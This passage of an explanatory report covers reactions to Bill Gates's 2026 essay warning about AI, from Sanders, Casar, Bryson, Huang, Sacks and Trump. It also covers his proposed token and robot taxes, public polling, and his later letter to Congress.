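Critics of the industry say AI companies exaggerate the dangers for financial reasons, to make their products seem powerful, raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Huang says the people issuing the warnings must have "ulterior reasons". Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a slower race could help the leader stay ahead. Because financial motives can explain both silence and alarm, they are poor evidence of what AI leaders privately believe.

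Executives may have other reasons to keep quiet. Coxon thinks they tone down their language to sound sensible, which suggests a fear of ridicule more than of investors. They may also fear the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Amodei's warnings have put him at odds with the Pentagon and the White House. Earlier this year the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to do something on safety grounds rather than its public warnings, but other executives could easily have concluded that caution would lose them business.

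Money and rivalry better explain why worried people keep building AI. Marks blames commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would take over. Similarly, Gates told GeekWire that most people in the industry say they might slow down if everybody else did.

The difference affects what governments should do. If executives were hiding what they know to please investors, a law requiring them to publish their test results would help a lot. It would help much less in a race where everyone already knows the danger and nobody wants to stop first. That problem requires a rule that binds all the competitors at once, such as the mandatory monitoring Gates wants for models that can design new molecules.

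## How was the essay received, and what has followed?

Gates's warning has won more support than his remedies. Critics with very different politics dislike his proposed tax, and the Trump administration rejects binding rules. There is no sign that any government has adopted a token tax or Human Reserved jobs because of the essay. Gates has since turned many of his ideas into a list of requests to Congress.

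| Who | View of the warning | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni, computer scientist | Agrees with much of it | A robot tax but no token tax; existing regulators |
| Joanna Bryson, AI ethics scholar | Agrees about crime and children, doubts that this time is different | A tax on the people who profit |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | Agrees | A pause and a ban on superintelligence |
| Representative Greg Casar | Shares the worry about jobs | A token tax that pays for new jobs |
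| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Expects more jobs, not fewer | Other taxes, and support for disrupted workers |
| David Sacks, adviser to President Trump | Calls fear of AI a panic | Safety left to developers |
| President Trump | Calls claims of serious harm a hoax | Self-regulation |

### Support for the warning

Sanders endorsed Gates's warning on 30 August, calling AI a "grave threat to jobs and the future of humanity", according to Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Says Bill Gates Is Right About AI Posing 'Grave Threat'* (2026). He also told Congress to stand up to the "Big Tech oligarchs". But Sanders's September bill would pause advanced AI development, which Gates has not asked for. Sanders would also spread the money from AI widely, whereas Gates would direct it to people and places that lose work.

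Casar introduced his token tax almost three weeks before the essay, so Gates publicized the idea but did not inspire the bill. They disagree about retraining, which Gates wants the tax to help pay for. TaxProf Blog quotes Casar telling The New York Times that relying on job training alone would be "like offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". Gates's own forecast supports Casar, because if machines learn new tasks as quickly as people do, a retrained worker may soon lose the second job too. But Gates also wants a stronger safety net, so he is not relying on training alone.

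The most detailed academic reply came a day after the essay, in a list of quick notes on a blog. Bryson (2026), in *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI*, agrees with Gates about cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and children, a subject she first wrote about in 2010, but does not accept that AI breaks with the past. She says there is no evidence so far that generative AI is a break from the internet, and mentions a European Central Bank researcher who is studying the question. The weak productivity figures fit her view, though Gates's claim is mostly about what AI will do next.

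She also points out that financial policy, not technology, caused the Great Depression. Gates could accept this, since he expects unemployment from AI to last longer because it has a different cause.

Bryson objects mainly to the tax. She argues that nobody can count robots, so governments should "tax the people making the money". Gates's $10-an-hour robot saves an employer $23,060 a year, of which the employer keeps $18,217 after 21 percent corporation tax. Raising that tax to 31 percent would collect another $2,306, more than twice what a 5 percent robot tax would raise, and no official would have to define a robot. But the employer would still be $15,911 better off with the robot and would still replace the worker. Bryson's tax would therefore serve Gates's aim of raising money but not his aim of slowing displacement. It would also raise less if competition forced the employer to pass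 the saving on to customers.

She calls Gates's plan for new institutions good but says it needs financing. She would have the Human Reserved category cover responsibility in every organisation rather than care work, and would give carers better technology because many now injure their backs doing the work by hand. This would keep people in charge but would not preserve many jobs. She would also charge companies "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe, instead of relying on the global slowdown that Gates would support but does not expect. A single large country could do this for everything sold within its borders.

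Huang rejects Gates's forecast about jobs. "I love the heck out of Bill … but I don't see what he sees," he told Fox Business. On tax, however, his view is close to Bryson's. Pringle reports that Huang favours taxes in general and is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the ultra-wealthy more. Such a tax would cost Huang personally, but unlike a token tax, it would not make Nvidia's chips more expensive to use.

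### The White House

On CBS on 21 September, Gates responded mildly to Trump's recent claim that serious harm from AI was a "hoax". He said Trump was "in the place that everybody else is in", where people first assume that AI is like earlier technologies (CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*). A week later he was more direct, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Bill Gates Says Trump Is Wrong to Hold Out Against AI Safeguards* (2026) shows.

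Between those two interviews, Gates made his most quoted remark on NBC's *Meet the Press*, broadcast on 27 September, where he said AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths". Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, presents this as a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. But Gates was talking about people with ill intent using AI, and he said it was "pretty hard to get to 100%". A billion people is about 12 percent of the world's population.

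On 29 September Trump had a two-hour lunch with the heads of AI companies. He told reporters afterwards that Gates no longer voiced fears about AI and had not done so the day before, according to the Russian state news site Vesti. Trump called the fears a fraud and compared them to predictions of global warming. Gates's later statements show no such change of mind, since in December he asked Congress for stronger defences against biological threats.

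Trump also called for "tremendous self-regulation" that day (Raw Story, *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI*, 2026). Gates had already rejected the idea in August, telling The New York Times, "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

Google and other leading developers nevertheless signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September that includes commitments on independent auditors, according to an article on an investment site, *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim* (Terzo, 2026). The accord's commitments go further than Trump's June order, which covers only tests of hacking ability. But a company can leave the accord if it dislikes what its auditor finds, whereas Gates wants binding rules.

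Sacks, a venture capitalist, stepped down as White House AI czar in the spring and now advises from outside. In mid-September he said of the fear of AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On 1 October he reposted clips attacking Gates's remark about a billion deaths. In one, Sacks is quoted as saying there are "no facts or evidence" for such numbers. Another includes the question of how Gates would stop Chinese models from developing the same abilities.

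Sacks is right to question Gates's figure of a billion deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, so Gates was describing something 20 times worse, and he offered no calculation. But even a repeat of 1918 would be reason enough to monitor biology models, as Gates proposes.

The question about China is harder to answer, and it is why Gates also wants an agreement with Beijing. Even without one, an American law could keep attackers from using the best American models until foreign models caught up, giving defenders time to prepare.

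Bolt (2026) offers a conservative alternative in *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths*, on the website Townhall, arguing that a free and competitive AI market is the best defence. This is plausible for cyberattacks, because a company can use a better model to find and repair its own weaknesses. It is less convincing for an engineered virus. Even if a rival model designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and distribute it to billions.

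### Unions, AI companies and other governments

On 2 December, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, went further than Gates by demanding an immediate pause in developing and deploying advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks. Fried describes her demand as one of a growing number of such calls, not as a response to the essay. Teachers would gain from Gates's suggestion that Congress consider reserving teaching for people.

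Gates and the AI companies have moved closer on safety rules. In his December letter, he endorsed recent proposals from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The endorsements are in slight tension with his August advice that AI companies should not be in charge of these decisions, although agreeing with a company's proposal does not mean letting the company decide.

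In February 2017, the month Gates first proposed a robot tax, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that left the tax out, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The resolution did ask the European Commission to examine whether social security systems would remain viable as robots spread. Mady Delvaux, the member who had led the work on it, complained that some groups in the Parliament had refused a forward-looking debate about workers.

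Just after the essay appeared, The Next Web's *How Bill Gates uses AI, and why he thinks nobody is preparing* reported that no EU member state had proposed taxing AI models or reserving work for people. Bryson, however, says most countries have already started building the institutions Gates wants, and that pretending otherwise makes their work less effective.

### Doubts about the messenger

AFP, the French news agency, predicted the day after publication that many in Silicon Valley and the Trump administration would push back, since they blame "doomers" for AI's bad reputation (TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026)). They could point out that Gates is one of the world's richest people and made his fortune at Microsoft, which a federal judge ruled in 2000 had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems. An appeals court upheld the core of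 that ruling a year later.

His past relationship with Jeffrey Epstein may hurt his credibility more. Epstein, a financier, had already been convicted of sex offences when Gates began meeting him. Gates calls the relationship a "huge mistake" and told Axios that it could affect how much weight his voice carries on AI, Tech Brew reports. On 10 June 2026, eleven weeks before the essay, he attended a closed-door interview with the House Oversight Committee, which is investigating Epstein (Marsano). He denies wrongdoing, according to ABC News.

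Gates's character matters more when readers have to take his word for something, above all for what AI executives have told him in private. It has no bearing on whether software can do a paralegal's job, and anyone can look up the payroll tax rate or read the Stanford study without trusting him.

Another objection is that Gates, despite his wealth, wants other people to pay. Bryson's alternative title for her post is "You really need to foot the bill, Bill". Gates answers that his investment profits go to his foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over two decades. That is about $10 billion a year, a large sum for a charity but only a fifteenth of the earlier estimate of what it would cost the US government if 10 million workers lost their jobs.

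After an earlier essay by Gates on AI, Elon Musk wrote, "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is." Fortune reported the remark in July 2023, a few months after Musk had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gates was less worried about AI than Musk then, but has since moved towards the fears that Musk and the other signatories expressed.

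That history also undercuts his claim to be "sort of the first one" to raise the alarm. The signatories had raised it more than three years earlier, and in June Amodei told ABC News that the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way". Gates himself had given a warning before the August essay, writing in January that terrorists using open-source AI to design a biological weapon were a greater risk than a natural pandemic, as Fortune reported at the time.

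According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Gates was shocked that there was not more urgency, which is a fair complaint even though he came to the issue late. The lawyers Forrest and Caravello think the essay is more notable for its author than its arguments, because Gates had spent years promoting AI's benefits. His change of mind may persuade people who ignored earlier warnings, but it adds little evidence for those warnings, since he was mostly responding to advances that others could also see.

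### What the public expects

Most Americans already shared Gates's view of jobs. Pringle reports that in a Pew Research Center survey published the week before the essay, 71 percent of US adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs, as Huang does. Young people were about as pessimistic, at 73 percent.

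Pew interviewed 5,410 adults for the 2024 figure. If the new survey was of similar size, a rise of seven points is too large to be due to chance. The essay cannot have caused the rise, because Pew finished the new survey before Gates published.

The question was about what people expect, not what they want governments to do. Someone who expects fewer jobs might support a token tax or oppose it for fear that China would overtake the United States. Even so, the result makes Gates's task easier than he suggests when he says most of society does not know how quickly AI is moving. Voters already believe jobs are at risk, although they may expect the losses later than he does.

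### What Gates has done since August

The largest commitment reported since the essay is a programme to spread AI's benefits, which the Gates Foundation and Google announced on 18 September. With $100 million in combined funding and help from Google's engineers, it aims to extend AI farming tools from 50 million to 200 million smallholders in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. That is about 67 cents for each additional farmer, enough for advice by phone but not for seed or fertiliser. Three days later, Gates announced a coalition for global access to AI, according to the title of a CBS video.

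The farming programme follows from the essay's hopes for farm advice in poor countries. It also makes Gates's foundation a partner of one of the companies he wants governments to regulate. Terzo notes that the foundation and the company have not made clear how they will divide the cost.

On 3 December he told an Axios summit that he expected significant cyberattacks every week (Stan). His open letter to Congress appeared the next day. He asks lawmakers to take these steps:

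1. Use AI in their own work.
2. Fund trials of AI in public services, and keep human help available.
3. Create one executive-branch office to direct AI policy.
4. Track AI's effect on jobs, fund retraining now, and make tax law favour employment.
5. Require developers to share safety evaluations before release and report serious incidents, and give regulators power to act.
6. Set federal standards for AI companions used by minors, with age checks and a ban on designs meant to replace human relationships.
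7. Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and build an early warning system that uses AI.

The tax request is less specific than the August proposal. Fried, Marsano and Stan all describe tax rules that favour workers over automation, and none of them mentions a tax on tokens or robots. Congress could meet the request by cutting payroll tax instead. That may be easier to pass while Republicans show no interest in taxing AI, but it would reduce government revenue when Gates expects the government to need more.

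Gates still wants Congress to identify work that "should be reserved for humans", and he now gives teaching as an example. Presumably he means that a teacher would be in charge and could use AI, as he suggested in August.

Gates's forecast has become bolder since August, when he wrote that AI would soon be substantially better than people at "many tasks". In the letter he writes "most tasks" and adds that there is no limit to how much better it can become. He concedes that the effect on jobs is still relatively small, which agrees with the national figures, but warns Congress that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late." His precedents for a large response are the public jobs of the Great Depression, the G.I. Bill that educated veterans after the Second World War, and the trillions of dollars spent during the Covid pandemic. Washington responded to the Depression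 and the pandemic only once the need was obvious. The G.I. Bill is a better precedent for acting early, as Gates asks, because Congress passed it in 1944, more than a year before the war ended, partly to prevent mass unemployment among returning soldiers.

Gates calls the plan bipartisan. He had told Axios in August that neither party was "very knowledgeable or being thoughtful about this". The new Congress first meets in early January 2027, so his 100 days will run until mid-April.
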